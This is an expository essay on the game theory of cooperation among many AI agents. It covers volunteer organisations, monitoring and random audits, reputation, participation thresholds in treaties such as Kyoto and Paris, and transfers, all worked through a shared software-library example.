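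Suppose success is worth 0.5 to each member, the costs of working are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 30% of the members must work for the group to succeed. Without an organisation, a group of ten never succeeds, because members are too unlikely to affect the outcome for working to be worthwhile. With a volunteer-based organisation, a group of ten succeeds about half the time, but a group of a hundred succeeds only about 2% of the time, because each member would rather leave the volunteering to others.

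An organisation that could enforce its choices would always succeed in this example by picking 30% of the members at random and making them work. Before the draw, even a member with a cost of 1 expects to lose only 0.3 and gain 0.5, so everyone would agree to it. Without enforcement, members with costs above 0.5 would refuse to work if picked. A platform that held agents to the result of a draw could therefore make a large difference without overriding anyone's initial consent.

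Battaglini and Palfrey prove that as the group size n increases, the probability of success approaches 1 even without an organisation if the number of workers needed, m, grows more slowly than n^(2/3). If m grows faster than that, the probability approaches zero with or without a volunteer-based organisation. The organisation still helps in finite groups, because its chance of success falls gradually and never reaches zero, whereas an unorganised group above a certain size has no chance. Battaglini and Palfrey think such organisations can be effective in groups with thousands of members, although the example shows that they can fail in much smaller groups when a fixed share of the members has to work. They conclude that societies with tens of millions of members need some power of coercion.

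### Could AI agents reveal their values?

People cannot directly show each other how much they value something, but an AI agent might let others inspect its instructions. If inspection revealed what the rewrite was worth to each agent, a large group could charge every agent about 80% of that amount. This would cover the cost and leave nearly everyone better off.

However, the principal has the same reason to understate the value as the agent had. A principal that values the rewrite at 0.9 could tell its agent that the value is 0 and save 0.72 units. Inspection would confirm that the agent was reporting its instructions honestly, but the principal would have misreported the value. The theorem would then apply to the principals.

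Lying might still hurt a principal if the same instructions governed the agent's other work, because an agent that believed the library's security was worthless might make poor decisions about which code to trust. A principal could avoid this by using a separate agent for negotiations, so the group would learn more by inspecting the agent that does the work. Records of how heavily an agent uses the library might be even better evidence, because a principal would have to give up some of the library's benefits to falsify them.

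Neeman's later result might apply to AI agents even if they can tailor payments to each party's relationship with every other. Lehrer and Neeman restrict their earlier result to anonymous rules partly because they expect that tracking all these relationships would take too much effort in a large group. Software could make that easier, but the later result does not require anonymity, and its central condition seems likely to hold for AI agents. Agents built on the same model and given the same public information may form nearly identical beliefs about everyone else, while their values differ because their principals have set them different tasks. Bets based on those beliefs could not reveal which agents need the rewrite.

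## Monitoring and punishment in large groups

In the participation game, every agent that signed the agreement ran its tests. But without an enforcer, an agent can sign and then skip the work. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can deter this by making future cooperation depend on past conduct.

The simplest such threat is the *grim* strategy, in which everyone tests until somebody skips a test, and then nobody ever tests again. An agent that skips one test in the library is 0.7 better off in that round but loses the gains from cooperation in every later round. The *discount factor* δ is the weight an agent puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. The lowest δ that deters an agent is 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.024 in a group of a hundred, the same as the chance of collapse that was enough to keep it from leaving. For the pollution treaty, FAO calculates that δ must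 be at least 1/2, however many countries take part.

Repetition thus seems to make cooperation possible in groups of any size. But the threat to stop testing works only if the agents would find out that somebody skipped a test and would then carry out the threat. Both conditions become doubtful in large groups.

### What a shared signal can reveal

Sugaya and Wolitzky begin with a one-bit public signal that is 0 if everyone cooperated in a round and 1 if anyone defected. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes it from 0 to 1.

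Suppose that each agent that intends to run a test fails to do so in 10% of rounds, independently of the others. A group of ten would still have no failures in 35% of rounds, but a group of a hundred would have none in only 0.003% of rounds. With a hundred agents, the signal would almost always be 1, whatever any one agent did. The group could instead use its bit to report whether the number of failures passed a threshold, but the chance that one agent changes the result also shrinks as the group grows.

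Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in a signal by its *channel capacity*, C, which is the most the signal can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what the N agents did. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, and one with eight carries at most three. When mistakes are independent, the amounts of information the signal carries about individual agents add up to at most C, so the average per agent is at most C/N.

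An agent that cooperates gives up what it could gain by defecting in that round. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium, the average gain that agents give up is at most

√( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ) × κ × ū,

where ū is the range of possible payoffs in a round and κ depends only on how often agents make mistakes. If (1 − δ)N/C is large enough, this limit is close to zero and agents do little more than what pays immediately.

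With δ = 0.99, agents value the future as if each round had a 1% chance of being the last. The first two columns below give (1 − δ)N/C, and cooperation becomes impossible when this ratio is large. The last two give a stricter measure, (1 − δ)N log N/C, and random audits make cooperation possible when it is small.

| Number of agents | One shared bit per round | One bit per agent per round | Ten random audits per round | Random audits of 10% of agents |
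|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 92 | 0.9 |

These numbers show how the difficulty grows, but they do not give a cutoff, because the constants in Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit are probably far from exact. With 10,000 agents in the diluted library, one shared bit and a 10% error rate, each agent could give up more than 3 units under the limit. An agent gains less than 1 unit by skipping a test, so the limit does not rule out cooperation even though the ratio is 100.

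The result also assumes that the range of payoffs stays bounded as the group grows. This is true of the diluted library but not of the fixed-benefit one, where even a tiny chance of triggering a collapse could deter an agent in a large group.

Because the limit applies to the average agent, a group can still monitor a few important members closely. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller with many buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a signal about the seller's quality is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, if a library has one maintainer and thousands of users, the users might need to monitor only the maintainer.

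### Auditing individuals

The information available to a group often grows with its size. On a marketplace where each seller has its own rating, C grows roughly in proportion to N, so their ratio stays roughly constant. A market price or a fishery's total catch doesn't become more informative in this way as more parties join.

A group can also audit its members at random. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider audits that reveal an agent's identity and action, with every agent equally likely to be audited in each round. They prove that a wide range of cooperative outcomes is possible if (1 − δ)N log N/C is small enough, where C is now roughly the number of audits per round. Apart from the factor of log N, this is the same expression that makes cooperation impossible when it is large.

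An agent in a large diluted library gains about 1 unit by skipping a test. If the group audits 10% of its members each round, a penalty of 10 units can deter skipping. Each agent has enough to lose for that penalty to work, because cooperation is worth about 2 units a round to it, or 200 over 100 rounds. If the group audits only ten of its 10,000 members each round, the penalty would have to be 1,000 units, which is more than an agent has to lose.

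A group cannot stop one agent from using a public library, but it can punish that agent by giving it more of the work. For example, agents in good standing could skip some rounds of testing while an agent that failed an audit kept testing.

Audits will also catch honest mistakes. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof, agents collect small rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds, so that good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Occasionally an agent is so unlucky that the group cannot penalise it any further, and the incentives stop working for that block. This is more likely to happen to at least one agent when the group is larger, which is where the factor of log N comes from.

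### Punishing the whole group

A group that cannot tell who defected might punish everyone, for example by suspending all testing whenever too many tests are missing. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, when payoffs stay bounded, such collective punishment requires patience that grows almost exponentially with the number of parties, even if the group observes everyone's actions perfectly.

The threshold has to let one agent's choice affect whether punishment happens, without triggering many punishments by accident. In a large group, one agent's choice determines whether punishment happens much less often than punishment happens by accident, unless the threshold is so extreme that the group hardly ever reaches it. A punishment that rare must be enormous to have any effect. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's reasoning, a thousand agents in the diluted library with a 10% error rate would have to look at least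 40 rounds ahead, and ten thousand would have to look more than a trillion rounds ahead.

The fixed-benefit library is again different, because collective punishment could work there. Suppose 10,000 agents normally have 1,000 failures a round and suspend testing for two rounds whenever they have 1,090 or more, which would happen by accident about once in 700 rounds. An agent that skipped its test would raise the chance of a suspension by less than 0.02 percentage points, but it would lose about 5,400 units if one occurred. Its expected loss would be about 0.9 units, more than the 0.7 it gained by skipping. However, the agents would have to be willing to give up 5,400 units each over failures that might all be honest.

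### Agents that always defect

The theory so far assumes that everyone responds to incentives, but in a group of thousands, a few members probably won't. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies groups in which some players always defect. The players are *anonymous*, meaning that each one's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.

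Suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of being a permanent defector. The group should expect about 100 of them, give or take 10. If a rational agent imitates a defector, the others see what they would see if there were one more permanent defector, which is almost as likely as the actual number. They therefore react almost as they would have if the agent had cooperated. Since defectors do better than cooperators in such a group, the agent gains by imitating them. This reasoning holds even if everyone sees every action and cares a great deal about the future.

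Suppose agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If 1% of the agents always defect, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula implies that a group of 10,000 can achieve at most 16% of the possible gain from cooperation, and a group of a million at most 1.6%.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that a community could split into smaller groups, but would lose some gains from trade. Letting players recognise each other doesn't help much if (1 − δ)√N is large. At δ = 0.99, this is 1 for 10,000 players and 10 for a million. Communication can help more. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2021) studies players who remember their partners but rarely meet the same one twice. Cooperation is impossible if they cannot talk, but becomes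 possible if partners can exchange messages, even if the messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them.

In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study groups that can treat their members differently. They find that, to deter defection, such a group must be able to hold a defector's payoff below the population average. Otherwise, punishing the defector hurts everyone else just as much, and rational players would rather defect too.

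Rewards for contributors do not meet this condition. Suppose 99 of a hundred agents test the diluted library and one never does. The defector gets 2.97 and the others get 1.97 each. The others could pay each other for testing, but their average would stay at 1.97, so the defector would still be ahead. An involuntary fine of 2 units would reduce the defector's payoff to 0.97 and make testing the better choice.

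Agents that work in pairs and recognise their partners do not need fines, because they can refuse to help a known defector and keep cooperating with each other. But if each act of cooperation also benefits the whole population, the defector shares in that benefit. If the benefit is large enough, refusing to help the defector no longer keeps its payoff below the average.

### Reputation in a large community

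A group that punishes individuals can still misjudge whom to punish. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares a fixed pair with a very large community whose members meet a new partner each round. Each pair's project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise. Each player sees its partner's record of successes and failures, but not who caused them.

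In the best arrangement found, a player sometimes permanently loses its good standing after a project fails. Players in good standing then refuse to cooperate with it, so their projects with it fail too, and they may lose their own standing even though they did nothing wrong. Refusals to cooperate can therefore spread through a community, whereas a fixed pair stops cooperating only after its own failures.

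The table gives the highest average payoff that patient players can achieve when p = 0.9, as a share of what they would get if everyone always cooperated. The gain from defecting is measured relative to a mutual cooperation payoff of 1.

| Gain from defecting | Fixed pair | Community | Community that can refuse to interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 89% |
| 0.55 | 94% | 0% | 88% |

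The community does well when the temptation is small, but a slightly larger temptation can end cooperation altogether. In the last column, players can decline a match without adding a failure to their own records, so an innocent player can avoid a partner with a bad record.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky assume that partners never settle for an outcome when both would prefer another that is also stable. Without this assumption, a community can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair. Their model also has infinitely many players, so it compares fixed pairs with communities but does not show what happens as a community grows.

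Reputation may fail entirely if players can edit their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), each player can erase individual signals from their record, as online sellers do when they bribe or threaten customers into withdrawing bad reviews. Players who live long enough defect almost all the time in this model if defecting is always better for them in the short run and a partner's action never rules out a signal they might otherwise receive.

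Players in this model can erase any signal that would lower their standing. A newcomer may cooperate to build a good record, but once its record is nearly as good as possible, it gains almost nothing by cooperating. If players live a long time, most of them have reached this stage. Some cooperation can survive with intermediate lifespans, but only if players have more reason to cooperate with defectors than with cooperators. Longer lives can therefore make cooperation harder, the opposite of what the grim strategy would suggest.

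### Would the others carry out the threat?

Even when everyone knows who defected, the grim strategy has the same weakness as the threat to disband after an exit. The agents would all do better if they resumed testing, so a defector would have little to fear. An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would not want to call off its punishments after a defection.

Besides the one-shot treaty model, Barrett's 1994 article contains a repeated game in which agreements must be renegotiation-proof. FAO presents a version in which the benefits level off as countries clean up more. Even if countries care almost as much about the future as about the present, full cooperation is renegotiation-proof only up to a certain number of countries. In one example the limit is 67. Making pollution cheaper to remove raises it to 102 but cuts the gain from cooperation by more than half.

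Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives a simpler limit. If z countries cooperate, each defector gets bz and each cooperator gets dz − c. Countries follow a strategy called *Getting-Even*. After one country defects, the others all defect for one round while the offender cooperates, and then everyone resumes cooperation. The others get b each during the punishment, but they would get dN − c if they forgave the offender immediately. Full cooperation is therefore renegotiation-proof only if

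N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the library, b and d are both 0.3 and c is 1, so the limit is four agents. In a group of four, the other three each get 0.3 by punishing and 0.2 by forgiving, so they punish. Forgiving yields 0.5 each in a group of five and 29 each in a group of a hundred. In the diluted version, full cooperation fails this test at every group size.

Barrett's limit varies widely with the payoffs. If b = d = 3 and c = 4, the limit is two countries. If b = d = 1 and c = 199, all 200 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 199 to receive 200, a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. The result does not cover partial cooperation, which might survive in larger groups.

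Barrett also finds that it would not help if countries always kept the agreements they signed when b and d are equal, as in the library. The limit is the same as in the participation game, because a punishment strong enough to stop a country from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. An AI agent that always kept its agreements would therefore be no easier to recruit in this case.

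A milder punishment might be more credible, but only if the other parties could not pay the punishers to forgive the offender. In Barrett's calculation, all the other parties punish together. The hundred agents could instead appoint three to skip their tests for one round while the offender and the other 96 kept testing. The offender would lose 0.9 in that round, more than the 0.7 it gained by skipping its test. The three punishers would each get 29.1 instead of 29, so they would prefer to punish. However, the other 96 would lose 0.9 each and could easily pay the three not to.

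An offender also gains more from continuing to defect when the punishment is mild. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) calculates this for an eight-player, ten-round public goods game that rewards players who cooperate to the end. The reward needed to deter a defection grows with the number of players who keep cooperating after it.

### Logs, identities and audits of AI agents

If each AI agent had its own log, the information available to the group would grow in proportion to the number of agents. It would not if the group had only a dashboard showing the total number of bugs. Random audits of a fixed share of agents could be enough, so nobody would have to read every log. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, that share would have to rise only with the logarithm of the group's size.

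Pei's result suggests that agents should not control their own logs. The result also holds if players keep all their signals but choose which ones to show each partner, so a complete log would not help if an agent could disclose only the flattering parts. Someone else would have to store the log and show it to each partner in full.

A persistent identity would make it possible to punish the agent that failed an audit. The identity would have to belong to the party that benefits from the agent's conduct, usually the principal. Otherwise a principal could replace an agent with a bad record with a new one. Replacing the agent may do less harm than selectively erasing its record. Pei cites work by Friedman and Resnick in which sufficiently patient players can still cooperate even though players can erase their whole record and start again.

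Agents built on the same model might also make the same mistakes at the same time, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result assumes independent mistakes. If mistakes are independent only between groups of K agents, their limit applies with KC in place of C. If all the agents share the same source of error, the limit no longer depends on N. Shared errors could make monitoring easier, because an agent that failed when all the others succeeded would stand out.

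Software agents may interact so often that the next round matters almost as much as the current one. If a principal expected to use the library for a year and the agents tested it every hour, 1 − δ would be about 0.0001. With one shared bit per hour, the ratio for 10,000 agents would be about 1 instead of 100. Splitting the same work into shorter rounds would lower the ratio only if the group also received information more often. If the group still tested hourly but received one bit per day, or 1/24 of a bit per round, the ratio would be about 27.

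Software could also carry out punishments automatically, so that the agents could not cancel them. The agreement would then be binding, but the agents would still have to decide whether to sign it, and in the participation game only four agents sign.

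## Minimum participation thresholds

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. A similar clause could bring far more than four agents into the library agreement. Suppose nobody has to test unless all hundred agents sign. An agent that refuses then cancels everyone's tests and loses 29 units. But if the other 99 would go ahead without it, it gains 0.7 units by refusing.

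A *participation threshold* is the number or share of parties, which can be less than 100%, that must sign before an agreement takes effect. With 100 parties and a threshold of 60, a group of 60 signers is stable. Each signer gets 17 units and would get nothing by leaving, because the agreement would lapse with 59 members. Each of the 40 outsiders gets 18 units and would get only 17.3 by joining. Since nobody gains by signing once enough others have, the threshold also acts as a maximum.

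Thresholds also protect early signers from ending up among only three testers, each losing 0.1. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, describes thresholds as a response to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

A threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone signs. If a hundred agents must all sign, an agent that expects another to refuse will expect its own signature to make no difference. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) points out that a threshold turns a public goods problem into a coordination problem. People in its one-shot experiment often failed to coordinate.

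### Would the agreement really lapse?

The threat to let the agreement lapse has the same weakness as the threat to disband after an exit. If 99 agents have signed and one refuses, the 99 might sign a new agreement with a threshold of 99 instead of giving up their gains. An agent that expects this has a reason to refuse. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) raises a similar doubt about whether players who care only about their own payoffs can credibly threaten to reject a smaller group that would benefit them.

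Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, defends the threat by arguing that stable coalitions are very small without a threshold, so a failed treaty leaves countries with almost no cooperation. This applies to the library if the 99 agents fall back on an agreement without a threshold, because only four would stay. But if they can write a new threshold into the replacement, it would be as stable as the original.

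A platform could automatically cancel the contract and return all deposits if one signature were missing. It would be harder to stop the other 99 agents from signing another contract the next day.

Some treaties also specify what happens if members leave. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a North Pacific fisheries convention between the United States, Canada and Japan that ends if any of the three withdraws. The four-country fur seal treaty of 1911 let any signatory end the whole treaty over an unresolved violation, after a nine-month delay. But a locust-control agreement with 14 signatories and a plant protection agreement with 22 end only if membership falls below three. FAO suggests that a harsher clause might not have been credible in the locust agreement. A few treaties are thin evidence, but they fit the idea that a threat to end the whole agreement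 is more credible in a small group.

### Signing errors

Even if every agent believes the threat, a single mistake can block an agreement that needs every signature. Suppose all the agents intend to sign, but each has an independent 1% chance of failing to, perhaps because a message gets lost. The chance that all of them sign is about 37% with 100 agents and about 0.004% with 1,000.

Lowering the threshold leaves room for mistakes but makes each agent's signature less likely to be decisive. With a threshold of 97 among a hundred agents, an agent's signature is decisive if exactly 96 of the other 99 sign, which happens 6% of the time. The agent then gains 28.1 units by signing, for an expected gain of about 1.7. If at least 97 others sign, it loses 0.7 units by signing, for an expected loss of about 0.65. The expected gain is larger, so the agent signs. With a threshold of 96, its signature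 is decisive only 1.4% of the time, and it would do better to refuse.

The table gives the lowest threshold at which every agent still wants to sign.

| Number of agents | Chance that all sign | Fixed benefit (b = 0.3): lowest workable threshold | Chance of reaching it | Diluted benefit (b = 3/N): lowest workable threshold | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
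| 100 | 37% | 97 | 98% | 99 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 981 | 99.7% | 992 | 33% |

In the fixed-benefit library, a well-chosen threshold works better as the group grows. In a group of a thousand, each agent has so much to lose that it will sign even if its signature is decisive only about once in 280 cases. In the diluted version, an agent that signs gains only about 2 units when it is decisive and loses almost 1 when it is not, so the threshold can leave little room for missing signatures.

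The right threshold depends on the error rate, which the agents may not know. If the true rate were 2%, a thousand agents would reach a threshold of 981 a little less than half the time. If it were 0.5%, they would almost certainly reach it, so each agent would prefer to leave the signing to others.

If the agents all fail together, the agreement should require every signature. Suppose one fault stops all thousand agents from signing 1% of the time, and otherwise they all sign. A threshold of 1,000 would then work 99% of the time, but no agent would be pivotal under any lower threshold. A simpler precaution against independent errors is to give every agent a second chance to sign. If that cut each agent's error rate to 1 in 10,000, all thousand would sign about 90% of the time.

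Sometimes nobody knows exactly how many participants are technically needed. Suppose the library is secure only if enough agents test it, and an agent is certain that all the others will take part. In the fixed-benefit version with a hundred agents, it should join if the chance that the project needs all hundred is above 2.4%, the same figure as for the fear of collapse. It would join even if the required number were equally likely to be anything from 59 to 100. In the diluted version, the chance has to be about a third, so an agent would stay out if the required number were equally likely to be 97, 98, 99 or 100.

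### Parties that will never sign

Some parties refuse because the agreement would make them worse off. In Kohnz's model, countries choose a threshold before they know how much they will benefit from polluting. Each then learns its own benefit and decides whether to ratify. If each country's pollution harms the countries as a group at least as much as it benefits that country, the best threshold is generally 100%. With any lower threshold, a country that expected all the others to ratify would stay out.

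If some countries benefit so much from polluting that they would never ratify, the best threshold becomes the lowest one that still persuades the others to ratify. Suppose each of a hundred library agents has an independent 10% chance that the burden of running a test would exceed 30 units, more than the test saves the whole group. Such an agent never signs, so an agreement that needed everyone would take effect about 0.003% of the time. With a threshold of 85, the others would all sign and the agreement would take effect 96% of the time. With a threshold of 84, each agent's signature would be too unlikely to decide whether the agreement takes effect for signing to be worthwhile.

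Kohnz finds that when there are more countries, the best threshold is a larger number of countries but a smaller share of the total. If some countries will never ratify, the expected total payoff is lower when countries ratify in turn than when they ratify at the same time, because a country that sees enough earlier ratifications may decide that its own is unnecessary. Public signature counts could have the same effect on AI agents.

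### When contributors lose their money

In the examples so far, a signer loses nothing if the agreement fails. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies groups whose members lose their contributions if too few others contribute. Suppose a security fix is worth 1 unit to each agent, and the agents get it only if at least six of them contribute 0.2 units each. If they could agree on which six should contribute, all six would be pivotal and the fix would go ahead. Nöldeke and Peña assume they cannot, so each of the n agents contributes with the same probability p.

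An agent gains 1 unit by paying if exactly five of the others pay. It is willing to leave the decision to chance only if the probability of this equals the cost:

C(n − 1, 5) · p⁵ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻⁶ = 0.2,

where C(n − 1, 5) is the number of ways to choose five agents out of n − 1. When this equation has two solutions, Nöldeke and Peña use the higher p, which gives everyone a better payoff. They prove that as the group grows, p falls fast enough to reduce both the chance of success and each agent's payoff, even though there are more potential contributors. Above 22 agents the equation has no solution, and nobody pays.

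| Number of agents | Chance of success if contributions are lost on failure | Chance of success if contributions are refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 84% |
| 22 | 47% | 70% |
| Very large | 0% | 60% |

In this example, the chance of success still declines with refunds as the group grows, but it does not collapse. Nöldeke and Peña prove that it declines with refunds whenever the cost of contributing is low enough, which here means below about 0.18 units, but they leave open whether it always does so at higher costs. Even without refunds, the chance of success does not always collapse. If each contribution cost 0.1 units, it would level off at about 79% in very large groups.

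These results assume that the number of contributors needed stays at six as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña cite an argument by Palfrey and Rosenthal that if this number grew in proportion to the group, agents that each decide at random whether to contribute would eventually stop contributing, however low the cost of contributing. AI agents could avoid this problem, with or without refunds, by picking the contributors with a shared random draw, much like Battaglini and Palfrey's volunteer-based organisation.

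### Who chooses the threshold?

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) examines why countries that hope to free ride would agree to thresholds that can make free riding harder. In its model, countries first choose a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In the library example, an outsider gets 1.2 units when four agents test and 29.7 when 99 do, so even an agent that plans to stay out has a reason to want a high threshold for everybody else.

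An agent that was sure to be the only outsider would prefer a threshold of 99 to one of 100. But an agent that signs would get 28.7 as one of 99 members and 29 as one of 100, so it should prefer 99 only if it has more than a 30% chance of being the outsider. If a fair draw picked the outsider, each agent's chance would be 1%, and all of them would vote for 100.

Carraro and colleagues find that countries may choose a participation threshold that leaves some of them outside the agreement. Kohnz reports that they also identify conditions under which all countries would agree to require full participation.

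Full participation is harder to agree on when the parties differ. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that countries that differ may settle on other thresholds. In the library example, an agent that saved only 0.005 units from each test would lose 0.5 units if all hundred agents tested. It would want a lower threshold, and could expect to be left out because it uses the library least.

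*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) surveyed delegates to international climate negotiations and found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high thresholds. Perhaps they hoped to become pivotal, since negotiators cannot ignore them if a treaty needs nearly every country to join. That power can also block a treaty, much as the need for everyone's consent blocked the library's rewrite.

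Harstad's *Flexible Integration* combines a minimum participation rule with mandatory participation, so that once enough parties want to take part, all of them must. In the model, this combination performs best among rules that treat all parties alike and never reduce cooperation when more parties are willing to take part. AI agents could use it only if someone had the power to compel the remaining agents to participate.

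### Experiments with thresholds

In *Not It*, McEvoy had groups of ten students decide whether to join a coalition while watching how many others had joined or opted out. Members paid nothing if the coalition failed. In theory, the first players to decide should all opt out and leave the cost to the rest.

With a threshold of three, coalitions formed in 96% of 52 rounds. Most of the first four players to decide joined, and 70% of the successful coalitions had more members than they needed. With a threshold of six, coalitions formed in 62% of rounds. At least half of the players in each of the first four positions in the decision order opted out, and 88% of the successful coalitions had exactly six members.

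McEvoy raised the threshold by increasing the cost of contributing from 7 to about 15 experimental dollars, so the conditions differed in both cost and threshold. In a coalition of six, each member earned about 3 dollars more than with no coalition, while each outsider earned 18 more. Some players may have blocked the coalition to keep others from profiting at their expense, but the experiment cannot separate this motive from difficulty in coordinating.

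Kosfeld and colleagues in effect let groups of four set their own threshold. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything to a public good. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them approved. In one version of the game, each unit contributed was worth 0.4 to every player, so three members could profit without the fourth. In another version it was worth 0.65, so two members could profit without the other two players.

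Groups formed organisations in 43% of rounds with the lower return and 61% with the higher one, and about three-quarters of these organisations included all four players. According to the 2006 version of the paper by Kosfeld and colleagues, when all four players were willing to join, they formed the organisation 69% of the time with the lower return and 91% with the higher one. When one or two players stayed out, the rest formed it less than 23% of the time with the lower return and less than 38% with the higher one. With the lower return, three members would each have gained about 3 points by forming an organisation without the fourth player, who would have gained 24.

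These players carried out a threat that is doubtful in theory, which made refusing to join much less attractive. But the fairness motive behind the threat may not work in large groups. In Kosfeld and colleagues' model, players dislike being behind others, and a weight sets how much they mind the average amount by which others are ahead. With the lower return, a player rejects a three-member organisation if this weight is above 0.48. By the same formula, a library agent would reject an agreement that left out one of ten agents only if its weight were above 15. If the agreement left out one of a hundred, the weight would have to be above 2,800, because the agent would lose 28.7 units by rejecting it and one outsider hardly affects the average.

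People might care more about a single free rider than an average suggests. The experiment used only groups of four, so it cannot show whether people would still reject the agreement when a hundred of them had much more to lose.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested groups that chose the threshold themselves. Its results suggest that concerns about fairness can prevent an agreement when the threshold allows some parties to free ride. Among 100 parties, a threshold of 97 might work better than one of 100 for agents that occasionally make mistakes, but worse for people who resent the three that might stay out on purpose.

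### Kyoto, Paris and other treaties

Thresholds in real treaties are usually well below 100%. Kohnz lists the International Criminal Court, which needed 60 ratifications from 139 signatories, and the whaling convention, which needed six from 14. Those six had to include five named countries, so any one of the five could block the convention.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. After the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 64%, or 47% without Russia. So although the number of ratifications passed 55 in 2002, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late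 2004.

A threshold can make a country pivotal, as it did Russia. But Russia's case is not evidence that the threshold overcame a strong incentive to free ride, because Russian emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that the country could meet its target without new cuts.

To take effect, the Paris Agreement of 2015 needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. No country produced more than 45%, so none could block the agreement alone. It took effect in less than a year. The thresholds gave each country some assurance that others would take part, but no reason to think the agreement would fail without its participation.

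The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60 ratifications. It opened for signature in September 2023 and received the 60th on 19 September 2025 (Pew 2025). Many countries joined around that time, and the total soon passed 60. If one of them had held back, another would probably have taken its place.

These thresholds apply only to a treaty's entry into force. Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. Both treaties continued without them, so a country whose participation was needed for a treaty to take effect could later leave without ending it.

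An agreement among AI agents would also need a way to count its parties. If it counted signatures, one principal could sign with fifty copies of the same agent and supply half the signatures for a threshold of 100. The library's agents could instead require that signers together account for a certain share of its use, much as the Kyoto Protocol required a share of emissions. Creating more copies would then not help a principal, but the agreement might be unable to reach the threshold without the library's heaviest users, who could demand better terms.

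## Transfers, penalties, exit costs and contract length

A heavy user that holds out for better terms is asking for a *transfer*, a payment from one party to another under the agreement. Transfers, penalties and exit costs change what a party gains by joining or leaving. An agent gains 0.7 units a round by leaving a library agreement with five or more members, whether the group has ten agents or a thousand. A payment or penalty of that size would keep it in the agreement, but someone has to bear the cost.

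### Paying others to take part

If four of a hundred agents have signed, they could pay each of the other 96 agents 0.7 units to join. Each of the four would pay 16.8 units, but with everyone testing, its payoff after that payment would still rise from 0.2 to 12.2. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that countries in a treaty can use the gains from enlarging it to pay others to join, sometimes until every country has signed.

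However, each of the four would rather let the other three pay, since it would get 29.7 as the only outsider if they carried on. In a later review, *International Environmental Agreements: Incentives and Political Economy*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) say that countries offering transfers must therefore be committed to cooperation, which makes the agreement only partly self-enforcing. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result is almost trivial, since cooperation is bound to do better if some countries are assumed to ignore their incentive to free ride.

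Less commitment is necessary if there are so few payers that the payments would stop if any one of them withdrew. Three agents could pay the other 97 to test, while running no tests of their own. Each test would save the three payers 0.9 units in total and cost them 0.7. If one payer withdrew, a test would save the other two only 0.6, so they would stop paying. Each payer gains about 6.5 units overall and would gain nothing if the payments stopped, so all three continue.

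This arrangement achieves 97% of the possible gain, but the agents that receive payments get 28.8 each, so every agent would rather receive payments than make them. The amount each payer must contribute also grows with the group, from about 23 units a round with a hundred agents to 233 with a thousand, which may be more than the payer has.

Differences between agents can determine who pays. If two agents save 0.6 from each test and the rest save 0.1, the two heavy users are the obvious payers. A light user that runs a test ends up 0.9 worse off, but the heavy users save 1.2 between them, so a payment between those two amounts leaves both sides better off. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, simulated an agreement to remove old satellites from orbit among twelve nations with very different launch rates. Transfers gave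 each member at least what it would get by leaving on its own. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable, and the best of these achieved 46% of the removals that full cooperation would bring. Its members were the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest.

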